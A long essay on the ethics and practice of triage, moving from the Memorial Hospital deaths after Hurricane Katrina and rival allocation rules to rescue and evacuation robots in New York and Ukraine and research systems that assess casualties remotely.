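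Two other doctors, whom the state did not arrest, spoke more openly. Ewing Cook told Fink that he had ordered extra morphine for a comatose cancer patient and had no doubt that it hastened her death. John Thiele, who injected patients on the second floor, said that "the goal was death".

The important triage failure came earlier, when nobody seems to have checked whether patients in category 3 still needed to wait. Staff had assigned the numbers on Wednesday, when few helicopters were landing, but transport was plentiful on Thursday. Fink notes that it is easy to forget to reassess people once they have a ranking.

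### Five rules for choosing

The Tuesday order, apart from the DNR exception, gave priority to the patients in most danger, which is a version of helping the worst-off first. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, calls the general principle "Maximin" and treats it as a principle of justice. Under this principle, we should give priority to the person who would otherwise be worst off, even if we could instead give several others smaller benefits. Parfit measures how badly off people are over their whole lives, so those who have already suffered more have a stronger claim to help. By that measure, Everett's eleven years of paralysis strengthened his claim. Medical triage is normally based only on a patient's present condition, which is also the most a drone could measure.

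To save the most lives, a medic has to compare each patient's chances of survival with and without help. Pou said she was trying to do the most good with limited resources, but choosing patients by "best chance of survival" is a different rule. A patient who will almost certainly live either way has an excellent chance of survival but gains little from going first.

Others would count years of life saved instead of lives saved, reasoning that a person who dies at 20 loses more than a person who dies at 80. The usual objection is that this rule always gives the lowest priority to old people and to anyone whose illness or poverty shortens their life. Counting only years of good quality would probably also lower the priority of disabled people such as Everett.

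Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected counting lives altogether. If he could save either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance of being saved. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* points out that he would do the same if the choice were between one person and five million.

One of Taurek's arguments, as Parfit reconstructs it, starts from what David may do. If David had the only means of rescue, he would do no wrong by saving himself and letting the five die. Taurek thinks that whatever is permissible for David must be permissible for us, so we cannot have a duty to save the five. Parfit replies that David may save himself because the life is his own. Someone who loses nothing either way has no such excuse, and medics are normally in that position.

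Taurek also denies that separate people's losses add up, because nobody experiences the total. Parfit replies with an example about headaches. Most of us understand the claim that fifty headaches in one person's life could be worse than one migraine. If fifty people have one of those headaches each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty, though nobody feels all of it. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* reports that Parfit, Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon all argue that equal concern for each person is itself a reason to let larger numbers count for more.

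I think Parfit wins the argument about strangers, but a lottery remains attractive when the numbers are equal or the estimates are worthless.

First come, first served also requires no predictions. A medic treats whoever arrives first and never has to judge one life against another. Its defenders value that simplicity, and it stops powerful people from using their influence to be treated sooner. But the order of arrival is rarely random. LeBlanc left early because her son had boats, and in a street full of casualties the rule would favour people near the road.

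### What medical ethics and the Geneva Conventions require

At its October 2023 assembly, the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, rescinded its statement on disasters and adopted one on public health emergencies, which now contains its position on triage. The new statement (WMA, 2023) defines an emergency mainly in terms of disease and toxins, but it also covers "a wide range of hazards".

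In ordinary circumstances, the statement gives priority to the people with the greatest health need, provided they can benefit. When needs overwhelm resources, it permits an expectant category, so doctors may leave some people untreated if others are more likely to benefit or if more people can be saved. It requires such triage to rest on open and defensible principles, adapt quickly to changing circumstances, and depend mainly on medical factors relevant to the person's health. Everyone affected has a right to know that such decisions are being made and what the criteria are.

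The rescinded statement, WMA (1994), was more specific in places. Doctors were to consider only medical status and predicted response to treatment. Ideally, experienced physicians were to do the sorting. The person in charge was to reassess regularly, and patients set aside were to have pain relief and, if possible, someone to stay with them. The 2023 text does not reserve triage for experienced physicians, which removes one obvious objection to a machine doing it, though the WMA may not have had machines in mind.

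Unlike WMA statements, which are professional guidance, the Geneva Conventions are law. Under the First Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this means nationality cannot give anyone priority. An army could not lawfully programme a medical robot to put its own soldiers ahead of enemy wounded with more urgent injuries.

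The Geneva rule excludes certain reasons for treating one casualty before another, but it leaves many cases undecided. If one casualty is in the greatest danger and two others would benefit more from treatment, there are medical reasons to treat either the one or the two first.

### Three casualties and ten minutes

Suppose a medic has three casualties and ten minutes before the scene becomes unsafe. The casualties' chances of survival do not change while they wait, and a half-finished treatment does nothing.

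| Casualty | Survival untreated | Survival treated | Gain | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 0.2 | 10 |
| B | 40% | 90% | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 85% | 95% | 0.1 | 5 |

The gain from treatment is the expected number of extra lives saved. A gain of 0.2 means that treating a hundred such casualties would save about 20 more people. The medic can treat A alone, for a gain of 0.2, or B and C, for a combined gain of 0.6.

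The life-years rule also depends on age. Suppose A is 20 and B and C are about 70, and that if they survive, A will live another 60 years and B and C another ten each. Treating A then adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 expected years, while treating B and C adds 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.

| Rule | Who gets treatment | Expected lives added |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off first | A | 0.2 |
| Most lives saved | B and C | 0.6 |
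| Most life-years, with these ages | A | 0.2 |
| Coin toss between the two options | A, or B and C | 0.4 on average |
| First come, first served | A if the medic reaches A first, otherwise B and C | 0.2 or 0.6 |

The last row assumes that the medic skips anyone whose treatment won't fit in the time left.

A coin toss gives everybody the same chance of treatment, but not of survival. No lottery can equalise the chances of survival, because A's is only 30% even with guaranteed treatment, while B's is 40% without any. Someone who wants to follow Taurek has to decide which kind of equality matters.

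Under the rule Pou described, "best chance of survival", the medic would treat C and then B, the same order as under the most-lives rule. If the medic had only five minutes, the two rules would lead to different choices. The medic would treat C under Pou's rule, because C has the best chance of survival, at 95%, but would treat B under the most-lives rule, because treating B adds 0.5 of a life and treating C adds 0.1.

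If only one estimate is wrong, the error has to be large to change which choice saves the most lives. A's chance of survival with treatment would have to be above 70% instead of 30%, or B's below 50% instead of 90%. Smaller errors are enough when they combine. If A's chance with treatment is really 50% and B's is really 70%, treating either patient adds 0.4 expected survivors, and the medic has no reason to prefer either. A machine could easily make two 20-point errors in opposite directions, for example by underrating the chances of everyone who lies still and overrating those of everyone who talks.

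The life-years answer depends on an estimate of age. If A has 30 years left instead of 60, the options tie at six years each, and a robot could make that mistake when estimating age from a camera image of a dust-covered face. Worst-off first requires knowing only that A is in more danger than B and C. But a strict version would treat A even if ten minutes of work raised A's chances from 10% to 11%, which is why the WMA's condition that the patient can benefit is important. Errors in the estimates don't affect the lottery or first come, first served, because neither uses them.

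Misjudging the time available can matter as much as misjudging injuries. With 15 minutes, the medic should treat A and B, for a gain of 0.7, and leave C. With 20 minutes, the medic can treat all three. A's condition is the same in every version, but A goes without help when the medic has only ten minutes and receives it when the medic has 15. A machine that gave A a grey tag because only ten minutes were available would have to withdraw it as soon as a second medic arrived.

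### The case for letting a machine choose

Fink cites a study in which experienced rescuers triaged the same patients very differently. Software can at least return the same answer for the same measurements, from the first casualty to the fiftieth, and it doesn't tire, whereas Pou slept scarcely an hour in three nights.

Applying a triage rule consistently helps only if the rule is good, because software repeats a bad rule wherever it runs. Medics make different mistakes, so one may catch another's, but if a robot misses a casualty, a second robot running the same program will probably miss that person too.

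I think a better argument is that people can scrutinize a robot's rules in advance. A programmer who wanted a robot to send DNR patients last would have to write that rule down before the disaster. LifeCare, the patients and their families could then have read it and objected that a DNR order doesn't address evacuation. Memorial's doctors adopted the rule in one meeting, while the water was rising. At a conference that Fink attended, the ethicist John Tuohey warned that people who don't know the rules, or feel shut out of making them, may lose confidence in those who care for them. The WMA's right to know the criteria also supports this argument.

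This benefit depends on having a rule that people can read. Many current systems learn from past cases and have no explicit rule about DNR orders. A model trained to predict survival could still learn to give patients with these orders lower scores, because fewer of them survive, partly since staff don't resuscitate them. Publishing the program would not reveal this, so its makers would have to test it on pairs of patients who differ only in whether they have a DNR order, and publish the results.

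### The case against

A fixed program keeps applying its rule even when the rule no longer makes sense. Everett was awake, joking and stable, and any doctor who sat with him for a minute had reason to question his triage number. Medics need discretion in such cases, but discretion also produced the DNR rule and allowed Cook to call the LifeCare patients "chronically deathbound" when he had not been on their floor since the storm. One compromise is to let a medic at the casualty's side raise a priority freely but require a reason for lowering it. DARPA's In the Moment programme instead matches an algorithm to one chosen person's values, which leaves open whose values to use.

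Biased survival estimates worry me more because they are hard to detect. At Memorial, most category 3 patients lost their drips and oxygen, and many died. A model trained on those records would predict that similar patients will die and rank them last, so they too would go without treatment. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem, because the predictions would keep coming true.

In the three-casualty example, suppose doctors had rarely treated people with A's injury, so the records put A's survival with treatment at 30% when it is really 75%. A's true gain is 0.65, slightly more than B and C together, so the machine sends the medic to the wrong casualties every time. Researchers can reduce the error by using data from places with ample resources, where such patients did receive full care. They can also report results separately by age, sex, skin colour and disability. Neither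 step fully solves the problem, but doctors learn from the same skewed experience, and their judgments are rarely checked this way.

Responsibility was unclear at Memorial even with no machine involved. No single doctor was officially in charge of assigning the numbers. Pou told *Newsweek* that sedating the remaining LifeCare patients was "a group decision". A spokesman for Tenet, the hospital's owner, told Okie that leaving the nine behind was "not a Tenet decision", and LifeCare's spokeswoman said she didn't know how the decision had been made. A triage robot adds a manufacturer, a buyer and perhaps a remote operator to the list of people who can blame someone else.

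A machine can also help by recording what it measured, what it recommended and who overrode it. Memorial's investigators had to piece together such facts from memories and decomposed bodies. People still have to answer for what a log records, and it makes sense to name them beforehand: an official who approves the rule and its thresholds, a medic who answers for the decision at the scene, and a manufacturer who answers for faulty measurements. Since Katrina, Pou has helped pass three Louisiana laws that shield health professionals from most civil suits over their work in disasters, except for wilful misconduct. If legislators extended that kind of protection to companies selling triage software, an injured person might have nobody to sue.

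### Should a machine ever assign the expectant category?

There is a serious argument for letting the machine label casualties expectant. If it labels A immediate because no other label is allowed, a medic may spend ten minutes on A while B dies. In the example, refusing to use the expectant category reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.4. SALT's question about current resources is meant to prevent such losses, and a machine that tracks every ambulance and casualty may have more information about those resources than a medic who can see only one street.

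Even so, I don't think a machine should assign it alone. Cook, a lung specialist with decades of practice, looked at Rodney Scott lying motionless on a stretcher and thought he was dead. When Cook touched him to make sure, Scott turned over and told him to take care of somebody else. Scott was still alive four years later. A robot that isn't allowed to touch anyone would have seen much the same thing Cook saw from a distance, and it could not have made that check.

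An expectant label also makes a mistake harder to discover, because medics stay away and the patient's death then seems to confirm the label.

The machine could instead report its estimate ("low chance of survival, needs about ten minutes") and suggest that medics go to B first. This saves the same lives in the example. But if A sinks to the bottom of a long list and nobody notices, the effect could be the same as assigning the category. The display should therefore show that A is alive and waiting, and why A ranks low. The program should also recalculate whenever a medic, an ambulance or more time becomes available. A person should examine A before anyone treats the label as settled. Once it is settled, someone should bring A pain relief and stay if they can.

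The hardest case is a scene that no medic can reach, such as a building under fire, where a robot has only one tourniquet or room for one passenger. It has to choose whom to help, since leaving everybody would be worse than making a defensible choice. I would let it rank people by a rule that the responsible authority had published in advance. The people it left behind should stay on the list for the next trip and should not be tagged as people for rescuers to pass by.

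## Rescue robots in use, from the World Trade Center to Ukraine

Rescuers first took robots into a collapsed building in September 2001, at the World Trade Center in New York, where they found nobody alive. In Ukraine, soldiers now send much larger ground robots to fetch the wounded from places that medics can't safely reach. Some can carry only one person, so somebody has to choose who goes first. So far people have made that choice and done nearly all of the driving.

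### The World Trade Center, 2001

The roboticist Robin Murphy led one of the four teams that worked on the World Trade Center rubble between 11 and 21 September, while there was still a chance of finding survivors. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes how the teams used robots to search for victims, find places where crews could dig down faster, inspect damaged structures and detect hazardous materials. The model they used most was the size of a shoebox and received power and commands through a cable. Robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, whereas a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. The robots could also enter gaps that were on fire or about to collapse.

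Rescue crews called the robots out eight times but used them on only four of those shifts, to search eight gaps. The average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds. In one 12-hour shift, a team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the remaining time waiting, because the pile was often too dangerous for the people who had to carry the robots onto it.

The robots ran into many problems in those few minutes. A piece of metal jammed one robot's tracks, and another robot shed a track, probably because heat had softened the rubber. Many gaps were full of paper, and debris blocked the camera for 18% of an average run. Thermal cameras, which can pick out a warm body under grey dust, were useless because the rubble was hot too. The only radio-controlled robot lost its connection seven minutes into a run. Its safety rope broke when the team tried to pull it out, and nobody recovered it.

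People also missed things that the robots had filmed. One video shows three sets of remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Searchers at the site watched it repeatedly but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they later reviewed the tapes. Murphy blames tiredness and the limits of human eyesight in such surroundings, and points out that searchers might miss a living person next time.

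Each robot needed two people, one to drive and one to handle the cable or rope. The second person worked the line more than twice a minute to free it from snags or help the robot over an obstacle. Casper and Murphy (2003), in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*, analysed the same operation in the first study of people working with robots in a real rescue. Its 17 findings covered matters such as the skills that the people and the robots each needed.

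Murphy counts the response a success mainly because rescuers accepted the robots. Rescuers judge a search by the survivors it finds, and the robots found none, though there may have been nobody alive in those eight gaps.

The results don't carry over directly to earthquakes. The towers were mostly steel, and the furniture and carpets that usually obstruct a robot had burned away or been crushed. In ordinary rubble, robots must also climb over chunks of concrete, and crews must wash blood off the robots between runs. Murphy's centre later gathered data at three collapsed buildings and ran six field studies with rescue workers. Murphy concluded that small robots help most in gaps too narrow or deep for anyone to enter, and in larger spaces that people may not enter until somebody has declared them safe, which can take eight hours.

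In 2004, Murphy considered autonomous control unrealistic and, for the near future, undesirable, because rescuers did not trust it. Autonomous steering seemed more achievable than autonomous recognition of victims. In 2020, Peña Queralta, Taipalmaa and colleagues judged in *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* that robots could search fully autonomously but that rescue still needed human operators. Most of the research they reviewed on teams of partly autonomous rescue robots used simulations or simplified scenes.

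### START by remote control

The World Trade Center robots searched for anyone they could find, and other early work used robots to help one victim at a time. In *Towards Robot-Assisted Mass-Casualty Triage*, Chang and Murphy (2007) considered what a robot should do when it finds many people. They proposed that responders drive robots into very large scenes, or places that were dangerous or hard to reach, and use them to sort casualties with START.

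The paper discusses how each sign that START relies on, from walking to mental state, challenges a robot's sensors, some more than others. A robot needs only a loudspeaker and a camera to ask people to walk and see who does. For the breathing rate, the camera has to show a chest moving under clothes and dust, and an operator who counts for 15 seconds must tell seven breaths from eight to know which side of START's limit the casualty is on. Perfusion has to be checked by touch, which the 2001 robots could not do. Assessing mental state requires a loudspeaker, a microphone and a casualty willing to answer.

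Chang and Murphy intended a person to drive the robot and interpret what it sent back, so neither the navigation nor the triage was autonomous. Some current research systems use software to interpret these signs instead.

### How people respond to a robot

START's first and last checks work only if casualties follow instructions given over the robot's loudspeaker. Someone who is afraid of the robot may stay put when told to walk. If they also ignore a simple command, the operator could easily conclude that they are confused and tag them "immediate". A medic at the scene can kneel down, take the person's hand and try again.

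The World Trade Center response produced no evidence about this because the robots met no survivors. The war in Ukraine has produced some, from individual cases. In April 2026, soldiers sent a robot to Antonina Horuzha, a 77-year-old woman who was trying to leave the ruined town of Lyman and did not think she had the strength, and she rode out on it. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*, the operators had attached a scrap of blanket with the words "grandma, sit down" to show that the robot was friendly.

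People near the front have good reason to fear an approaching robot. According to Military Times' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026), the unit that collected Horuzha also uses robots to deliver ammunition. An earthquake survivor may be less afraid, or may not know what the robot is for.

The First Separate Medical Battalion, a Ukrainian unit, builds its own evacuation robot, MAUL, which carries the casualty in a closed steel capsule with a small light and an encouraging message on the wall. The capsule has a radio because a frightened soldier might try to crawl out. The radio is also one of the few ways to learn how the casualty is doing. Murphy had recommended two-way audio on every rescue robot for much the same purpose.

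### Carrying the wounded in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers turned to robots because first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive drones steered by onboard video, attack almost anything that moves near the front. AFP's *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues* puts the danger zone at up to 10 km behind the line on the Ukrainian side. In The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, says the army has lost the "golden hour", the period after an injury when treatment is most likely to save a life. Asia Times, reporting from a brigade near Kharkiv, gives an average wait of a week for evacuation, and some of the wounded have died waiting.

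Ukrainska Pravda's *Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (2025) describes one rescue in detail, reported from the medical battalion's control room. Two men were sheltering in a dugout near Russian positions in the Donbas. They had been wounded that morning, but the battalion waited until late evening and spent the day planning a 20 km route around mines, mud, wreckage and ambush drones beside roads.

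Vadym, a 24-year-old who used to repair cars, drove the MAUL remotely, watching a screen. The picture was poor, and his commands took effect after about a quarter of a second, during which the robot travels about a metre at 15 km/h. Navigators told him where to turn and which side of the road to keep to. A pilot scouted part of the route with a small drone, the robot's chief engineer stayed on the line, and medics waited with an armoured vehicle. The battalion also had dispatchers, a radio operator, an electronic warfare team and someone whose only job was to record each step and mistake.

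The first trip took about three hours. A more experienced operator, Antin, drove the second. The soldiers at the dugout loaded the casualty the wrong way round, with the radio at his feet, and as they closed the lid an FPV drone exploded above the robot, lightly injuring them. Antin drove back mostly at 20 to 30 km/h to avoid overturning while staying ahead of the next drone. The passenger eventually reached the radio and reported that he was alive but far too hot, because the engine heats the capsule. Both men survived. Surgeons amputated one of the first man's limbs and saved the second man's arm.

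The MAUL needed a roomful of people, compared with two for a robot in 2001, but most of the MAUL's team worked out of the enemy's reach.

### What goes wrong

Many rescues take several attempts. Shortly before, the same battalion had evacuated a soldier 33 days after he was injured and put on a tourniquet. Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* reports that six earlier attempts had failed and at least four robots had been lost. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (2025) describes the seventh attempt, in which the MAUL hit a mine on the way out and covered 37 of its 64 km on a damaged wheel. A drone then dropped a munition on it, but the capsule protected the soldier. In January 2026, another casualty reached safety only on the 11th attempt, after two robots had been lost, as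 Levytska (2026) reports in *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt*.

Evacuation robots sometimes need soldiers' help. In Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline*, an FPV drone disabled a robot carrying a casualty, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit had to go and get him. In Vovchansk in December 2025, a mortar crew pushed a robot out of a snow-covered crater before it reached its casualty, according to Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone*. When a brigade sent a robot for wounded civilians in September 2026, soldiers walked the whole route with it as protection, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people*.

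The capsule can also make it harder to escape. An operator with the call sign Magician told AFP that the robot he was using to evacuate a wounded man hit a mine. For five minutes he believed the man was dead, until he saw him on his monitor crawling clear of the smoke. His team sent a second robot for the 15 km ride. The man might not have got out of a closed capsule. In LB.ua's *Evacuating wounded from kill zone* (2026), the robot commander Andriy Kushnerov explains that a capsule like the MAUL's stops shrapnel, while the open cradle on a slower model, Termit, lets the passenger escape.

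A medic stays in contact with the casualty and helps prepare them for loading, but little treatment is possible while the robot carries them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*. If they need immediate care, the robot may have to stop near another Ukrainian position. Some casualties therefore need treatment before they can travel. In November 2026, a wounded guardsman received more than a litre of blood where he lay before a robot carried him 14 km (Vivdych, 2026, *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*).

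### How often it works

Robotic evacuation is no longer rare. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers by robot in its first year. Its robots made more than 18,000 trips that year, about 30 for every soldier evacuated, so they must have carried something else on most trips. Nobody has published how many evacuations the corps attempted, or how many passengers died.

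Estimates of the robots' reliability vary widely. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told The Strategist that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions. An officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Both figures include cargo runs. Both may be right, because a robot can turn back without being destroyed and conditions differ along the front.

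The published rescues probably make robots look better than they are. Units announce their successes, often with video, and Ukrainska Pravda ended its report on the two men with an appeal for money to build another MAUL. Ihor Lutsenko, a serviceman who founded a centre for aerial reconnaissance, told LB.ua that robots often fail to arrive and that some return with only the remains of their passenger. He considers them generally unsuitable for carrying the wounded and wants heavily armoured vehicles instead. In August 2026 a company commander drove an unarmoured pickup truck to collect two wounded soldiers who were stuck on a road, strapped to a robot that an enemy drone was already hunting.

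Lutsenko's objection is a good reason to buy better vehicles but a weaker reason to stop using the present robots, because the alternative is often to wait for days or to send a crew who may all be killed. But where an armoured ambulance can get through, it can bring a medic, whom a robot can't replace.

Robots are also starting to steer themselves. In November 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot drove almost 20 km with nobody at the controls, on a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, notes that this frees the crew to watch for mines and drones. Only the navigation is autonomous, and a person still has to decide where the robot should go.

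### Who decides the order

Commanders decide when to send a robot for the wounded, and they consider the danger of the route as well as the injuries. When the MAUL returned from its first trip, the second man had been wearing a tourniquet since 8:30 that morning and could lose the limb, or eventually his life. Russian drones had become more active over the route, but the battalion's commander, Asan Charukhov, sent the robot back. Some of his soldiers argued that they should have waited. He answered that the road was clear now, but that by tomorrow it might be mined or there might be nobody left to save. Ukrainska Pravda does not explain why the other man was taken first.

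Evacuations also compete with cargo runs for robots. In Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire*, the battalion commander Serhii Pavlyshyn describes a day's plan in which one robot will take food to the front and bring back a casualty, and another will deliver supplies and retrieve a broken mortar. He says a single evacuation can take 15 to 20 hours, during which the robot is unavailable to anyone else. But plans can change quickly. Militarnyi's *Ground Robotic System of Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade Saves Wounded Infantryman* describes operators who learned during a cargo run that a man nearby had a serious leg injury. The robot was reassigned and carried him more than 13 km. Medics later said that a delay of a few hours could have killed him.

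Commanders cannot make these decisions from triage categories alone, because the categories contain no information about the road. To save the most lives, a commander has to multiply how much evacuation would raise a casualty's chance of survival by the chance that the robot gets there and back. If evacuation would raise one casualty's chance by 0.5 and the robot has a 40% chance of completing the trip, the result is 0.2. A casualty with a gain of 0.3 and a 90% chance of a successful trip should go first, because the result is 0.27. Commanders who applied this rule every day would keep sending robots to the safer positions and leave the most exposed soldiers until last. They may reasonably decide not to follow it that strictly, since they need people to hold the exposed positions.

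Larger robots would ease the choice a little. *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a car-sized machine that reached Ukraine's National Guard in November 2026 can carry three casualties at once. This figure is the machine's stated capacity rather than a record of rescues, and a single hit would endanger three people instead of one.

### Robots that would treat people

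Robots that treat casualties are still at the planning stage. In May 2026, DARPA asked small companies to propose swarms of small robots that could serve as medics. Peck reports that a proposal had to meet at least two of four requirements: to drag a casualty 10 metres onto a litter, with several robots combining their strength if one was too weak; to wrap around an injured limb as a splint; to inject medicines; and to link up into a "smart tourniquet" that clamps onto a limb and stops arterial bleeding. DARPA also wanted the system to assess wounds and deploy itself, so it would have to do some triage before treating anyone.

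DARPA believes this is achievable because of recent progress in swarming and self-assembling robots. But a company could meet two of the requirements, such as dragging and splinting, without doing anything about bleeding, which DARPA names as the main cause of preventable death from injury.

The Surgical Competition is further along. DARPA closed applications on 30 October 2026 and will hold the scored contest from 20 to 26 March 2027. The robots will have to perform surgery and learn new tasks from a few examples. The winner would still need approval as a medical device before ordinary use.

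### When the robot is what runs short

While a robot is carrying or treating one casualty, it cannot help the others, and it may be lost on the trip. A drone that only sorts casualties can label one person and fly on to the next without depriving the first of anything.

Suppose a commander has one robot to evacuate two casualties, no replacement is coming, and a failed trip destroys the robot. The second casualty gets out only if both trips succeed.

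| Chance that each trip succeeds | First casualty gets out | Second casualty gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |

If 97% of robot evacuations succeed, the order of evacuation mainly affects who waits longer. That is roughly the 92nd Brigade's success rate, assuming every robot that survived also completed its mission. In the worst conditions, where the rate is 20%, the order comes close to determining who lives.

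The commander also has to decide when to stop trying. In one of the first big robotic evacuations, soldiers used about four robots to bring back a single casualty, according to Euromaidan Press. The medical battalion's chief of staff, Ihor Ivashchenko, told Ukrainska Pravda that no drone is worth as much as a soldier's life, and that soldiers fight better if they know someone will come for them. Both points are fair if only money is at stake, but when robots are scarce, a fifth robot sent for the same soldier might have been able to rescue someone else.

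Treatment robots would make the choice harder still. Several might clamp themselves around a woman's leg to stop the bleeding, then detect a man nearby with a better chance of survival. Going to him first would be ordinary triage if they had never reached her, but now they would have to let go of her leg, and she would start bleeding again.

Someone who counts only expected survivors will see no difference, as long as the count includes the harm of letting go. But there are practical reasons to treat letting go differently. She would almost certainly bleed if the robot let go, while the man's better chances are only an estimate made from a distance. A comrade may have stopped pressing on her wound because the robots had taken over. And soldiers who know that a robot can abandon them halfway may refuse to let it start.

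The safest rule is that a robot may not withdraw a treatment that is working unless a medic orders it to. Engineers could avoid much of the problem by having the robot fasten an ordinary tourniquet, which stays on the leg when the robot leaves. The same problem arises when a robot is carrying a casualty, but that fix isn't available because the robot can't leave behind anything that would carry the person the rest of the way.

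## How a robot assigns a triage category: three research systems

The robots that carry the wounded in Ukraine go to people whose injuries somebody has already reported, but a triage robot has to assess injuries itself, normally without touching anyone. Research teams have tried this with spoken questions, with cameras, radar and general-purpose image models, and with probability tables supplied by medical experts.

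### From sensor to report

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process in a system that the University of Pennsylvania built for DARPA's contest. First, a drone flies over and records video with a colour camera by day or a thermal camera by night. Its software finds people in the video and calculates each person's position. It treats sightings within two metres of each other as the same casualty, so it could count two people lying side by side as one.

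A wheeled ground robot then goes to each position. When an operator signals that the robot is well placed, its sensors record for 10 to 15 seconds. Radar picks up the chest moving with each breath, and a thermal camera picks up warm air at the nostrils.

A camera can measure heart rate using remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour by an amount too small to see. Software averages the colour of the visible skin in every frame, filters out changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, and takes the strongest remaining rhythm as the pulse. Radar can also measure heart rate, because the chest wall moves slightly with every beat.

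Image models then check photographs from two angles for blood and wounds. The robot speaks to the casualty, a speech-recognition program transcribes any reply, and a language model judges whether the reply is coherent. Another program tracks the casualty's joints to detect movement. The robot combines these results into one report, which a medic sees as a coloured icon on a map, with a photograph.

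### START without hands

A robot can replace some of START's checks better than others.

| START check | What a robot can use | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Walks when told to | Loudspeaker and camera | The reason a person stays put, such as deafness, fear or a trapped foot |
| Breathes | Chest movement on video or radar, warm breath on a thermal camera | The second check, after opening the airway |
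| Takes more than 30 breaths a minute | The same sensors, for 10 seconds or longer | Precision near the limit |
| Has a wrist pulse, or quick capillary refill | Heart rate by camera or radar, visible blood | Whether enough blood reaches the hand |
| Follows a simple command | Loudspeaker, microphone and joint tracking | A medic's ability to try again by touch |

Like a human operator, software can easily miscount near START's breathing limit, because one breath in a 10-second count changes the result by six a minute. It can also exclude the fastest breathing. In *Contactless Respiratory Monitoring on Heterogeneous Mobile Robots*, Rampure, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used three different robots to measure breathing and filtered out rhythms outside 8 to 35 breaths a minute. The burned man in the earlier START example, who takes 36, falls just outside that range. The filter weakens signals gradually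 beyond its limits, so the software might still detect his breathing, but it would probably miss someone taking 50 breaths a minute.

These robots also took 94 to 140 seconds to complete a full run of measurements, while a medic using START takes less than a minute. At the robots' pace, one robot would need about one and a half to two hours to assess the 54 casualties in DARPA's final, not counting travel between them.

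Heart rate is a poor substitute for the wrist pulse. A medic who feels a pulse at the wrist knows the blood pressure is high enough to push blood to the hand. Someone who has lost a lot of blood may have no wrist pulse but a fast heartbeat that radar detects easily. A robot that treated any detected heartbeat as a pass would miss some of the people this check is meant to find.

### When a robot calls someone dead

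START requires opening the airway before assigning a black tag. A robot without hands cannot do this, so it cannot distinguish a dead person from one whose tongue is blocking the airway and who may need only a few seconds of help.

Even the finding that someone is not breathing rests on weak evidence. Rampure and colleagues had volunteers hold their breath for 20 seconds in the middle of a recording. Their software scores each stretch of signal for regularity and discards the irregular ones, and it consistently discarded the breath-holds. If it discards every stretch, it reports that it found no reliable signal. This avoids giving an unsupported number, but the output is the same for a person who has stopped breathing and a person who is barely visible to the camera.

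The program finds the chest from the shoulders and hips before it looks for breathing, so it could distinguish a casualty who isn't breathing from one whose chest it can't see. No breathing for 20 seconds with the chest in clear view is a reason to send a medic immediately, while having no view of the chest is a reason to move the robot.

In *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones*, Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues (2021) replaced the black tag with a violet code, which means that the person may be dead and a responder must check on the spot. Their first draft included the black tag, but after discussion at a conference they decided it was unethical to declare a person dead remotely. The drone cannot open an airway, but it can use its loudspeaker to ask a bystander to roll the person into the recovery position while they wait for a responder.

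The researchers asked a panel of 15 specialists to assess the procedure. About nine in ten respondents agreed that violet should mean "waiting for reassessment", but only two-thirds agreed with assigning it to anyone who seemed unconscious and showed no signs of life. After watching drone footage, they split evenly on whether a drone was useful for seeing an unconscious person breathe. If drones often fail to show breathing, some people who are breathing will be coded violet.

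### ARTEMIS, which asked questions

*ARTEMIS* (Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes a triage classifier on a four-legged robot at Purdue University. The robot uses its camera to search for a human shape, walks up to the person and asks in English what is wrong. The classifier is a small neural network with four hidden layers. It takes 207 inputs, including age, vital signs and the main complaint, and assigns a level from 1 (most critical) to 5 on a scale that emergency departments use.

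The team trained the network on emergency department records from Yale's hospitals. The network chose the right level 74% of the time overall and 99% of the time for level 1. The 99% is much less impressive than it looks, because almost all the level 1 "patients" were blends of the same few hundred people, which makes them easy to recognise. Only 0.1% of the records, or roughly 270 of the 268,469 left after cleaning, came from level 1 patients. To balance the levels, the team generated artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones, until each level had nearly 118,000.

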